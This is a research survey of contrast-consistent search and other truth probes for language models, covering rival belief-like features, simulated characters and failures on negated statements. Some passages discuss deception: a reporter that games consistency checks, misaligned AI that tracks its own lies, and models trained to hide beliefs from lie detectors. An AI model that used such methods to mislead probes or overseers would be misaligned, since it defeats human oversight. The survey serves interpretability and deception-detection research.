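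A researcher could limit the distortion by normalising by type only while searching for a direction. Laurito and colleagues similarly normalised each cluster separately in training but tested the probe on data normalised as a whole, because they wanted a feature that exists in the model's ordinary activations. For compound statements, a researcher could find a direction in the separately normalised data, then fit only the probe's scale and constant on activations that still differ by type. Additivity would then measure the model's own difference between "and" and "or" sentences, including any part that comes from the connective alone.

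## Which features other than belief pass every constraint?

The serious alternatives to belief are features that would be useful for a model to compute, such as what a character in a story believes or what most people think. Whether a feature passes the constraints depends on how its value for a compound statement relates to its values for the parts, so we can test each one by hand.

### Worlds, stories, people and crowds

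A possible world is a complete way things could be. In one such world, Lima is smaller than Bogotá and penguins can fly. Every statement is either true or false there, and compound statements follow the truth tables, so "true at that world" is a truth assignment. This feature satisfies the constraints from negation, the bounds on "and", additivity and any other law of logic, because the laws of logic hold at every possible world.

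"True in the Sherlock Holmes stories" is similar, except that the stories leave some facts open. Neither "Holmes was born on a Tuesday" nor its negation is true in the stories, and a feature that gives both 0 breaks the law of negation. A reader would more naturally give Tuesday a credence of one in seven, which amounts to spreading weight over all the worlds that fit the stories. Such credences are coherent.

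A consistent person's opinions pass too, even if they are wrong about a whole topic. Suppose someone denies that aspirin relieves pain and believes that penicillin kills viruses. If this person also denies "Aspirin relieves pain and penicillin kills viruses", the three opinions fit a truth assignment, though not the actual one.

Someone who lies about medicine by reversing every answer also denies the statement about aspirin and affirms the one about penicillin. But the conjunction is false, so the liar affirms it despite having denied its first half. Reversed answers violate additivity by exactly 1, so the laws exclude this liar. They still admit someone who is sincerely mistaken, as well as a careful liar who invents a consistent false story.

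Groups are less straightforward. Let A be "Lima is larger than Bogotá" and B be "Lima is older than Bogotá", and suppose that three people hold these views:

| | A | B | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share who agree | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each person is consistent. The share who agree with each statement is an average of three truth assignments, so it is coherent. Additivity holds because the share for A (2/3) equals the share for "A and B" (1/3) plus the share for "A and not B" (1/3). The majority accepts A and B separately but rejects both "A and B" and "A and not B", so its additivity error is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma.

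The share of people who believe a statement passes only if everyone either believes or disbelieves it. If 10 percent of people neither believe nor disbelieve A, the shares for A and "not A" sum to 0.9, and the squared negation error is 0.01. Averaging people's credences instead of counting their yes-or-no beliefs avoids the problem.

The feature "true and easy to verify" fails both the negation and additivity constraints. Either the Milky Way contains an even number of stars or it doesn't, but nobody can easily verify which. The feature therefore gives 0 to both "The Milky Way contains an even number of stars" and its negation, so the negation error is 1. "Paris is in France" scores 1, but its conjunction with either claim about the stars scores 0, which violates additivity.

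| Feature | Negation | Bounds on "and" | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth at another possible world | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Truth in a story, with credences for the gaps | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One consistent person's opinions, right or wrong | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Share of people who agree, if each is consistent and has a view | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| What most people believe, with no ties or abstentions | Passes | Fails | Fails |
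| Answers of someone who reverses the truth | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| True and easy to verify | Fails | Passes | Fails |

### Is nearly coherent good enough?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that too many structures other than belief satisfy coherence. Their examples include truth at some world, what most Westerners believe, and being true and easily verifiable. The last two resemble majority opinion and "true and easy to verify". Only truth at a world passes the tests above exactly. But Herrmann and Levinstein also expect many structures to satisfy coherence "(approximately)" even over a wider range of sentences, and approximate coherence may be enough for a structure to rival belief.

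On a dataset of well-known facts, some features other than belief probably violate the constraints too rarely to be ruled out. If 5 percent of the contrast pairs concern something hard to verify, "true and easy to verify" has a negation error of 1 on those pairs and 0 on the rest, so its average loss is 0.05. A truth probe that outputs 0.90 for a true statement and 0.20 for its negation has the same loss under CCS. Majority opinion also rarely violates the constraints on such data. If 90 percent of people accept each of two true statements and their errors are independent, 81 percent accept both, so the majority is right about the conjunction too.

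The failures become frequent on other data. If 70 percent accept each statement, only 49 percent accept both. If 90 percent accept each statement, a conjunction of seven is enough to bring acceptance below half, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A researcher can therefore reveal the failures of these two rivals without labels, by using contested statements, long conjunctions and questions that nobody can answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can test coherence on the number of stars in the Milky Way without knowing that number, and "true and easy to verify" fails by the largest amount on such questions.

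So their two examples approximately satisfy the constraints only on easy datasets. Their conclusion still holds, because for each failing feature there is a similar one that passes. The share of Westerners who agree can replace the majority view. The credences of someone who has looked up every easy fact and is undecided about the rest can replace "true and easy to verify". A model might well encode either of these replacements.

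### Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would pick up a character's opinion instead of the facts. They used film reviews and the model Chinchilla, as in the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed". Each text began by saying that Alice is an expert on the sentiment of reviews and that everyone copies her answers. The review came next, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the usual pair of endings, "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

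CCS and the other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. The random words had affected only some of the CCS probes, whereas Alice's opinion affected them much more uniformly. A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions showed a similar effect, but it was as clear only when the text stated Alice's view several times.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, instead of tracking Alice's beliefs. The two features have the same value on every text in the dataset, so the results can't distinguish them.

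Compound statements could distinguish a feature that tracks Alice's opinion from one that detects matching words. Suppose Alice thinks a film is good and long, and the text ends with "It is good and short". Alice would reject this, but she would accept "It is good or short". A word-matching detector finds one match and one mismatch in both sentences, so it would probably score them the same. The constraints on "and" and "or" would therefore count against the word detector but not against Alice's opinion.

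A further experiment removed the matching words. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about, and the dataset had fourteen topics. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no answer for the final text, which was about a company half of the time. The researchers used only the other topics to decide which sign of the probe meant "true", to test whether the probe would give wrong answers about companies.

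The CCS probes did well on the other topics, but on companies almost half of the 50 probes gave Alice's wrong answer. When the prompt showed Alice answering everything correctly, the probes were accurate on companies too, so the description of her habit must have changed what they found. Two methods without a consistency term, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, remained accurate, although plots showed that Alice's habit had also affected the activations.

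This is better evidence that CCS can follow a character, but this Alice is lying rather than mistaken. Additivity would exclude the feature if it also reversed every compound statement about companies, but not if the model represented her as sincerely confused about them.

In a post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to find the beliefs of real groups. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and hoped to show that CCS was finding the view of people with that stance. The probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including that Chinchilla was too weak, that their code had a bug and that their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was 90 to 95 percent likely to be true, though they were less confident than before the experiment.

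### Do later experiments find characters' beliefs?

Lampinen, Li and colleagues reported a clearer case in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using supervised probes on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-no questions. Half of the training prompts told the model that it was "opposite day", so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the model was expected to give. They then put existing conversations in front of the questions.

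One conversation portrayed the model as a chakra enthusiast who ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe still classified general science questions roughly as before, but its classifications of questions about chakras reversed. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 99 to 95 percent on general questions and from 78 percent to zero on chakras. In another conversation, two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect.

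CCS usually labeled the questions better than chance when there was no conversation, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions related to it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. The role in the chakra conversation is like the person in the table who is wrong about a whole topic and right about everything else. Lampinen and colleagues did not test compound statements, but if the feature's values for those follow the truth tables, it would satisfy every law of logic.

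Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less movement. They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters, including Darwin, and applied supervised truth probes to falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. Fine-tuning on in-character answers produced convincing characters but raised the probe scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12.

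By comparison, training a model on narrow harmful data, which can make it misbehave more generally, raised falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28. Role-play therefore seems to leave a model's record of settled facts mostly unchanged, while some other kinds of training alter it.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the activations contain information about a character's beliefs that is separate from truth. Labels guided each probe to the intended direction, but an unsupervised search has only the constraints and the prominence of each feature to go by. Nobody knows whether the direction for the character's beliefs would also satisfy the laws for compounds.

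### Why new laws may not help

Farquhar and colleagues used the Alice experiments to support their doubts about richer constraints. They expect that methods with more consistency properties will still find the beliefs of simulated agents. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model predicts text better if it represents what other agents believe, including political groups, cultures and famous people.
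2. Capable models therefore have features for these beliefs, in a form similar to their own knowledge.
3. Other agents' beliefs naturally satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge.
4. A loss built from those properties cannot distinguish a simulated agent's beliefs from the model's own.
5. Adding another property does not help if it is also true of the simulated agent's beliefs.

The third premise is doubtful for real people, who are often incoherent, and false for the majority view of a group. But the model's own beliefs may be incoherent too. Farquhar and colleagues note that even approximately coherent credences take so much computation that a superintelligent system might not have them. If a model simulates a character whose opinions are more coherent than its own, the extra laws could favour the character's opinions over the model's.

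The second premise is more open to challenge. Farquhar and colleagues consider it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. If so, a method would have to search for that difference, which the laws of logic do not describe. Farquhar and colleagues tried to think of a suitable property to search for but could not find one.

Compounds might also help in practice, because a simulated belief passes the extra tests only if the model computes what the character would think of the whole compound. A model might evaluate "A and B" without computing Alice's view of it. The extra laws would then exclude her simulated beliefs, even though a real Alice's beliefs would satisfy them. The Alice experiments contained no compounds, so they did not test this.

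However, a model is likely to represent some simulated agents as thoroughly as its own view. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. Working out what would follow if one were wrong is useful, so a capable model may often represent such an agent. The agent's beliefs would be true in a nearby possible world, and no law of logic excludes that world. When the team polled themselves, they gave a probability of about 70 percent that unsupervised consistency methods would not directly help with alignment.

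*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raised a similar problem before CCS existed. It describes a powerful model that predicts what will happen, with an added part, the reporter, that answers questions about it. An honest reporter translates the model's knowledge into answers, while a bad one gives the answers a human would believe. One of the paper's proposals is to compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise inconsistencies, since a reporter that handles each input separately may give contradictory answers.

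Their counterexample is that "a bad reporter can play the 'look consistent game'". They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. Cheating might also take less computation than honest translation when the model's knowledge is very complicated, since the checks depend mainly on what humans can notice. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might make honesty much easier than cheating.

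A linear probe on a frozen model cannot learn a cheating strategy of this kind, because it can only read features that the model already has. But the model may already compute a consistent set of human opinions in order to predict human text, and the probe could find those opinions instead of the model's own credences.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training on feedback. Suppose an evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. An honest agent and an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict then earn the same reward throughout training, so a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, the outcome is worse, because every fully capable agent predicts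 the evaluator. The theorem covers feedback on behaviour, not constraints on internal features, but the difficulty is similar because two candidates agree on everything the training measures, so training cannot separate them.

### Can researchers check the candidates one by one?

Collin Burns anticipated the problem of rival truth-like features when CCS first appeared. In a 2022 post about the paper and its place in a wider plan for AI alignment, he accepted that the method might find "what a human would say" in a future model, but argued that researchers could still identify the model's belief.

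Burns hypothesizes that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so may help the model, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so would rarely help unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could list these features by finding one with a low loss, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If one of them is the model's belief, researchers need only a little information to pick it out. Burns guesses one to three bits (two to eight candidates) and thinks that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would be manageable.

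Burns proposes choosing between the candidates without labels by asking questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The "what a human would say" feature should be close to 50 percent on these, while the model's belief should be confident. A harder case is a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Burns suggests that a misaligned AI must keep track of when it is lying, so the disagreements between the two candidates should be easier to predict from its representations than from the honest candidate's. He presents both ideas as sketches.

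Farquhar and colleagues dispute almost every step. They argue that a model can represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, and that the beliefs of many groups and individuals would be useful for predicting text. They add that some features may appear only under particular prompts, so the model's own knowledge might be missing from the list. They also cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy.

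They add that simulated agents need not be human. A superintelligent misaligned system would probably have a good model of an aligned one, and both would confidently answer questions beyond human ability. Even the human candidate could pass the confidence test wherever people are sure of something false. Burns's test for lying also fails to rule out an agent with sincere but mistaken beliefs, because such an agent doesn't know when it is wrong and has no lies to keep track of.

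The list could also be long because the logical constraints allow a feature to follow different views on unrelated topics. Suppose a model represents only its own belief and the typical human view, and the dataset covers twenty unrelated topics. A feature could follow either view on each topic and evaluate compounds by the truth tables, which gives 2²⁰ coherent combinations, about a million. Most are probably not features of the model, but the probe in the chakra conversation behaved much like one, following the role on one topic and the facts elsewhere.

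Checking even a short list requires an independent way to establish what a model believes. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

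### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the weakness of coherence by combining it with three other standards. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it approximately obeys the laws of logic or probability, also works for compound statements, and does not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
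- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write, in the way that a belief should guide action.

They regard coherence as necessary because a measurement that changes with the wording reveals little about what the model thinks of the world. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same credence, even though no logical connective links them. They don't think adding more complex compounds would make coherence sufficient.

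Requiring accuracy rules out rival features that disagree with known facts, such as what is true in a world where penguins can fly, or what a person who is wrong about all of medicine believes. Checking accuracy requires labels, so the method as a whole is no longer unsupervised. The labelled statements must also be uncontroversial, which excludes many questions that people would most like to ask a model, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. On uncontroversial statements, truth coincides with what scientists accept and with what is easy to look up, so accuracy can't separate these features. Probes chosen for accuracy alone also did badly once the researchers added negated statements.

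Uniformity requires a direction to keep the same meaning across subjects, so one that reverses on certain subjects would fail. If a direction represents truth for cities, numbers and plants, a researcher has some reason to trust it on questions without known answers. But a model could also represent the scientific consensus in the same way for every subject, and that feature would be accurate and coherent too.

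Testing how the model uses a feature has the best chance of separating belief from other features that pass every constraint. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its advice depends on that representation. The same test could compare two candidate features. If one represents only Alice's opinion, shifting it should change the model's prediction of what Alice will carry, but not its own advice.

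Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive test for use exists, because researchers do not understand how a model's parts combine to produce its output. A false belief about umbrellas has an obvious effect, but the effect of most beliefs depends on the model's goal. A deceptive model also benefits from true beliefs, but its output would be quite different from that of an honest model with the same beliefs.

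Role-play makes the test harder still, because a model playing Alice uses her opinions to decide what to write. Sturgeon and colleagues measured something close to this. They had models assert a character's false belief, then either challenged the belief or asked a question that depended on it. Llama defended the belief 14 percent of the time and reasoned from it 34 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 62 and 70 percent after more thorough character training. The more a model relies on a character's beliefs in this way, the less clear it is that they belong only to the character.

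## Do truth probes work on negated statements?

Researchers can compare a model's belief with competing beliefs only if their probe measures the same feature in every sentence. Inserting "not" is the simplest change that should reverse a sentence's truth value, but several probes that looked accurate on other statements misclassified most negated ones.

### Adding "not" to common facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a supervised method that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. The method trains a probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data.

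Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They read activations from the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers and kept the best of ten probes in each case. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They started with negation because formal theories define credences over sets of statements that contain the negation of every member, so a measure of credence should at least work on negated statements.

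The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50.

| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Last layer | Fourth-last | Eighth-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated scientific facts | Companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
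| Companies | None | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | None | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | Scientific facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

In the rows where the training data included negations, it also included the affirmative version of every test statement, such as "The earth orbits the sun", labeled as true. Even with this and hundreds of negations on another subject, the probes did little better than chance.

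Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate they suggest is "true and contains no negation", which would label every negated statement false and so score about 50 percent. Scores of 37 to 41 percent require a feature that tends to reverse when "not" appears.

### Two ways to negate, and what CCS did with "not"

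CCS usually forms a contrast pair by appending "Yes" and "No" to the same text, so the pair can be built without using "not". Inserting "not" changes the statement itself, as in "Cats are not mammals". The law of negation applies to both kinds of pair, but a probe that works on one may fail on the other.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs of the second type, made from the same facts, companies and negations. The probes achieved very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, where a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.25. But their accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent. (It cannot fall below 50, because the researcher picks the better of the two signs.)

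At the fourth-last layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones, which shows that it had learned to detect "not". Its combined answer for a typical pair is ½[0.990 + (1 − 0.012)] = 0.989, so it accepts the affirmative statement in nearly every pair and is right about half of the time. At the eighth-last layer, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so the probe must have reached its low loss through some other feature. Its accuracy there was 50.2 percent.

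Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the activations, which should have hidden the word "not". Normalisation gives affirmative and negated statements the same average and spread on every number in the activation. But it doesn't equalise the correlations between those numbers, which a nonlinear probe can use. The reported probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 units. This can't be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann say the other methods they tried had similar outcomes. The type of model may matter too. LLaMA only predicts the next token, and GPT-J, the one such model that Burns and colleagues tested, reached only 62.1 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for UnifiedQA.

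Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with similar pairs. They trained CCS on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" paired with their negations, and separately on pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four". On LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, CCS did about as well as supervised probes on new subjects. Probes trained on the number pairs, including those trained with CCS, were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

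Marks and Tegmark used linear probes on short, uncontroversial statements built from templates. They took activations from a layer nearer the middle of the model, at the full stop instead of the last word. Any of these differences could explain their better results, since neither team varied them one at a time. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore a risk of training CCS on "not", but it isn't inevitable.

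### A truth direction and a direction that reverses

Marks and Tegmark suggest that activations can contain two features that both separate true from false affirmative statements. One is truth, and the other might be "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements like "Beijing is in China", but with falsehood in negated statements like "Beijing is not in China".

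The probability of the text behaves the same way. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Across statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the text's probability under the model was 0.85 without "not" and −0.63 with it. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text that made no factual claims. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict, so the successful truth probes must have detected more than how probable the text was.

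Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the same situation with two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements of either polarity (affirmative or negated). A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when the statements are negated. This second direction corresponds to the exclusive or of "true" and "negated", the same kind of combination that Marks found for names and "not". Bürger and colleagues observed both directions in LLaMA and Gemma models.

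An invented example with four statements shows how this leads to scores below chance. Each position below gives the reading along the general direction, then the reading along the reversing direction. The reversing feature is twice as strong as the general one.

| Statement | Truth | Position | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
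| Beijing is in Peru | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in Peru | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Beijing is not in China | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Both probes use a method that Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. The probe's direction runs from the average position of the false statements to the average position of the true ones, and a positive reading means "true". The probe built from only the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), or (1, 2) after halving, so a statement's reading is its first number plus twice its second. The reading for "Beijing is not in Peru" is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies this true statement as false. It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated statements incorrectly.

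If the general feature has strength g and the reversing feature has strength r, this probe's reading for a true negated statement is

g² − r²

The probe is wrong on negated statements when r is greater than g, gives no information about them when r and g are equal, and is right when r is less than g. In all three cases it classifies every affirmative statement correctly, so testing it only on affirmative statements would not reveal the problem.

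Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixes the probe. The second coordinates cancel, so the two true statements average to (1, 0) and the two false ones to (−1, 0). The probe's direction then lies along the general feature alone, and all four readings have the right sign.

The same directions can be calculated from the lines that separate true from false within each polarity. If t_A is the line from false to true for affirmative statements and t_N is the line for negated ones, then

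general direction = ½(t_A + t_N)  and  reversing direction = ½(t_A − t_N)

Here t_A = (2, 4) and t_N = (2, −4), which gives (2, 0) and (0, 4). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses this two-by-two arrangement of truth and polarity to study small language models.

The repair fails if the training data contains too few negated statements. If they make up a share n of the data, the second numbers cancel only partly, and the reading for a true negated statement is 1 − 4(1 − 2n), which is positive only when n is above 37.5 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 affirmative ones, a share of roughly 3 percent. This small share may help explain why accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 percent, although their probes were nonlinear and could in principle have learned to treat negated statements separately.

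Experiments with balanced data support the account. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, probes improved mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also made probes more accurate on other subjects, although neither set contains the word "not". According to Bürger's forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, a supervised classifier built from truth and polarity directions was 94 percent accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios in which a model itself produced lies, the classifier scored 95 percent, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for CCS.

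A probe can classify statements more accurately without having found a direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish words along each probe's direction and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B's output moved towards "TRUE". A score of 1 means that the model's output for the false statements became the same as for true ones. Adding negated cities to the training data raised the score of mass-mean probes from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it had made probes more accurate on these statements. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

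### The reversal depends on the layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions across a model's layers. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, focusing on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one.

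From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked well on negated statements.

The strengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

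Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. For affirmative and negated statements about cities, the directions separating true from false were opposite at layer 6, roughly perpendicular at layer 11 and aligned by layer 15. The four-point example reproduces this sequence if r starts above g and then shrinks. Model size had a similar effect on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, whose truth directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

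The original failure fits this pattern less well. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of LLaMA 30b, where a general truth direction should have replaced the reversing one. Perhaps that older model handled negation less well, or the last word of a sentence is a worse place to probe than the full stop. Researchers can't assume that a probe will work on negated statements just because it uses a late layer.

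Poulis and colleagues also found limits that remain after simple negation has stopped causing trouble:

- Counting. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, close to chance. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so their truth was readable, but along a different direction.
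- Arithmetic. Probes trained on sums with one operation got much worse on sums with two or three. Those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.
- Instructions. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth direction for simple and negated facts almost perpendicular to the one without the question. In some layers, probes trained without the question did far worse when it was present.

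The third limit matters for CCS because its training texts usually contain a question, and a direction found in such texts may not carry over to plain statements. The harder tasks also had longer texts, so length may explain part of the first two limits. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues leave open whether larger models or models trained to reason have the same limits.

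### Which contrast pairs expose the reversal?

CCS uses no labels, so only its contrast pairs can keep it from learning the reversing direction. In the four-point example, the pair "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" has readings of 1 and −1 along the general direction, and 2 and 2 along the reversing one. The consistency term penalises pairs whose readings are not opposite, so it penalises the reversing direction but not the general one, even in an early layer where the reversing feature is stronger.

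With appended answers, the outcome depends on how the model encodes "No". If "Beijing is in China. No" has the same position as "Beijing is not in China", the pair offers the same protection. But the model might encode "No" as changing the truth of the text while leaving the sentence affirmative. The text would then be at (−1, −2), opposite to "Beijing is in China. Yes" along both directions. Both directions would satisfy the consistency term, and the reversing one would score better on the confidence term because its readings are larger.

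Adding negated sentences with appended answers would not help in that case. "Beijing is not in China. Yes" would be at (−1, 2) and "Beijing is not in China. No" at (1, −2). These points are again opposite along both directions. The loss compares the two answers to each sentence but never a sentence with its negation. This is an example of Farquhar and colleagues' theorem that the answer to each question can flip independently of the others.

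Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal made the missing comparison in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They trained probes with the standard CCS loss on statements followed by "Yes" or "No". They added two measures of whether a trained probe treats opposed statements consistently, but they did not add polarity to the loss, despite the name "Polarity-Aware CCS".

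For a statement S and its negation, a coherent probe should give "S. Yes" the same output as "not S. No", and "S. No" the same output as "not S. Yes". The first measure, polar consistency, is the average squared difference within these two combinations, with a minus sign if "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences between S and its negation. The second, the contradiction index, is

P(S. Yes) × P(not S. Yes) + P(S. No) × P(not S. No)

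Both are best near zero. The next table applies them to two invented probes.

| | S. Yes | S. No | not S. Yes | not S. No | CCS loss | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent probe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Reversing probe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The reversing probe accepts both S and its negation, but the CCS loss is the same for both probes.

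Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Their statements came in pairs, one expressing a harmful belief and the other a safe one. In one dataset of 625 pairs, the two statements differed only by "not". "Not" appeared in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones, so a probe that just detected the word would be only about 53 percent accurate. A mixed dataset of 622 pairs also included rewordings, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

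Across these two datasets, probes reached at least 75 percent accuracy in 28 percent of the layers of models with 2 billion or more parameters, but in only 1.6 percent of the layers of smaller models. The median contradiction index for large models that reached this accuracy was 0.41. A coherent probe has an index of 0.41 when it outputs about 0.71 and 0.29, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5, so even the better probes were not very decisive.

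As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, far more than the differences of 0.030 and 0.073 between the two real datasets. So the probes responded to the meaning of "not", not just to an extra word. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence of knowledge encoded in the model, but a probe for offensiveness would also respond to "not", and their labels distinguish harmful from safe statements, not true from false ones. They also selected layers by accuracy for this comparison, which favours layers where the probe already handled both polarities.

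### Is negation a secure constraint?

The law P(S) + P(not S) = 1 is as secure as any law of probability. Whether a probe obeys it for sentences with "not" is a separate question, and a low CCS loss on appended answers does not settle it. A researcher could put the missing comparison into the loss by adding

[P(S) + P(not S) − 1]²

where each probability is the average that CCS calculates from "Yes" and "No". In the example, this term is 0.01 for the coherent probe and 0.49 for the reversing one.

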